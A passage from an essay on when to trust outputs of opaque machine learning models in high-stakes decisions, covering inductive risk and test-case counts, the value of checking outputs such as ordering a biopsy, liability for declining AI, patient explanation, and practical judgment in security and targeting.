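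Stakes affect how much testing a model needs as well. Sullivan, in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, argues that inductive risk, the risk of accepting a hypothesis that turns out to be false or rejecting one that is true, raises the standard for validating a model against the world. A simple calculation shows how steeply. Suppose a model has been right in every one of n test cases. The table gives the smallest n that would rule out, at the usual 95% level of confidence, an accuracy at or below the threshold:

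| Cost of a wrong action, relative to the benefit of a right one | Threshold | Test cases needed, all correct |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.5 | 5 |
| 9 times | 0.9 | 29 |
| 99 times | 0.99 | 299 |
| 999 times | 0.999 | 2,995 |

Even one error raises the number of cases needed. The cases also have to come from the right class, and a hospital that needed 299 elderly patients with a rare blood disorder might wait decades. In high-stakes, unusual cases, the model's track record will often be too short to justify acting on the output alone. Knowledge of the model's workings would be most valuable in these cases, if it were available.

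A user who can check an output should sometimes do so even when its probability of being right is above the threshold. Suppose the surgeon gains 1 by operating if the output is right and loses 9 if it is wrong, and the output is 95% likely to be right. Operating at once is worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 9, or 0.5 on average. A perfectly accurate biopsy would let her operate only when the output was right, which is worth 0.95 minus any loss from the biopsy itself. She should order it if that loss is less than 0.45. A surgeon who accepts the output provisionally has a reason to order the biopsy, whereas one who fully believed the output would see no point in it.

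Refusing to use a model's output must be weighed the same way, because doing nothing can also harm people. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* argues that a physician could in principle be liable for *not* using a high-performing AI device if it would probably have avoided a misdiagnosis. It adds that courts must consider how hard these systems are to adopt. Britain's National Health Service has identified at least 29 compliance steps, 20 of them legally necessary, and the systems' opacity and unreliability in practice are a deeper obstacle. A doctor has a good defence for declining to use a model that hasn't been tested on patients like hers, but a weaker one if she declines only because she can't explain a model known to make fewer mistakes than she does.

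The formula includes only what people put into it. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* argues that physicians owe patients explanations of diagnoses and treatments out of respect for their dignity and autonomy, and that relying on a black box in the straightforward way erodes this care even if the box is powerful. A patient who must choose between surgery and waiting may want to know why surgery is the better option, and the system's 95% accuracy doesn't explain that. One could add this loss of care to C, but it's hard to say how large it is, and some people would deny that accuracy can make up for it.

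Accepting an output also doesn't settle what to do about it. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, describe security staff whose opaque system flags an unarmed person as a threat. Someone looks at the video, sees no weapon, and the mistake goes no further. If the same system controlled a weapon that chose its own targets, people might be unable to intervene. They also point out that a targeting system can correctly identify an enemy soldier but miss a reason not to attack him. Acting on the output could then be wrong even though it is true and its probability is very high.
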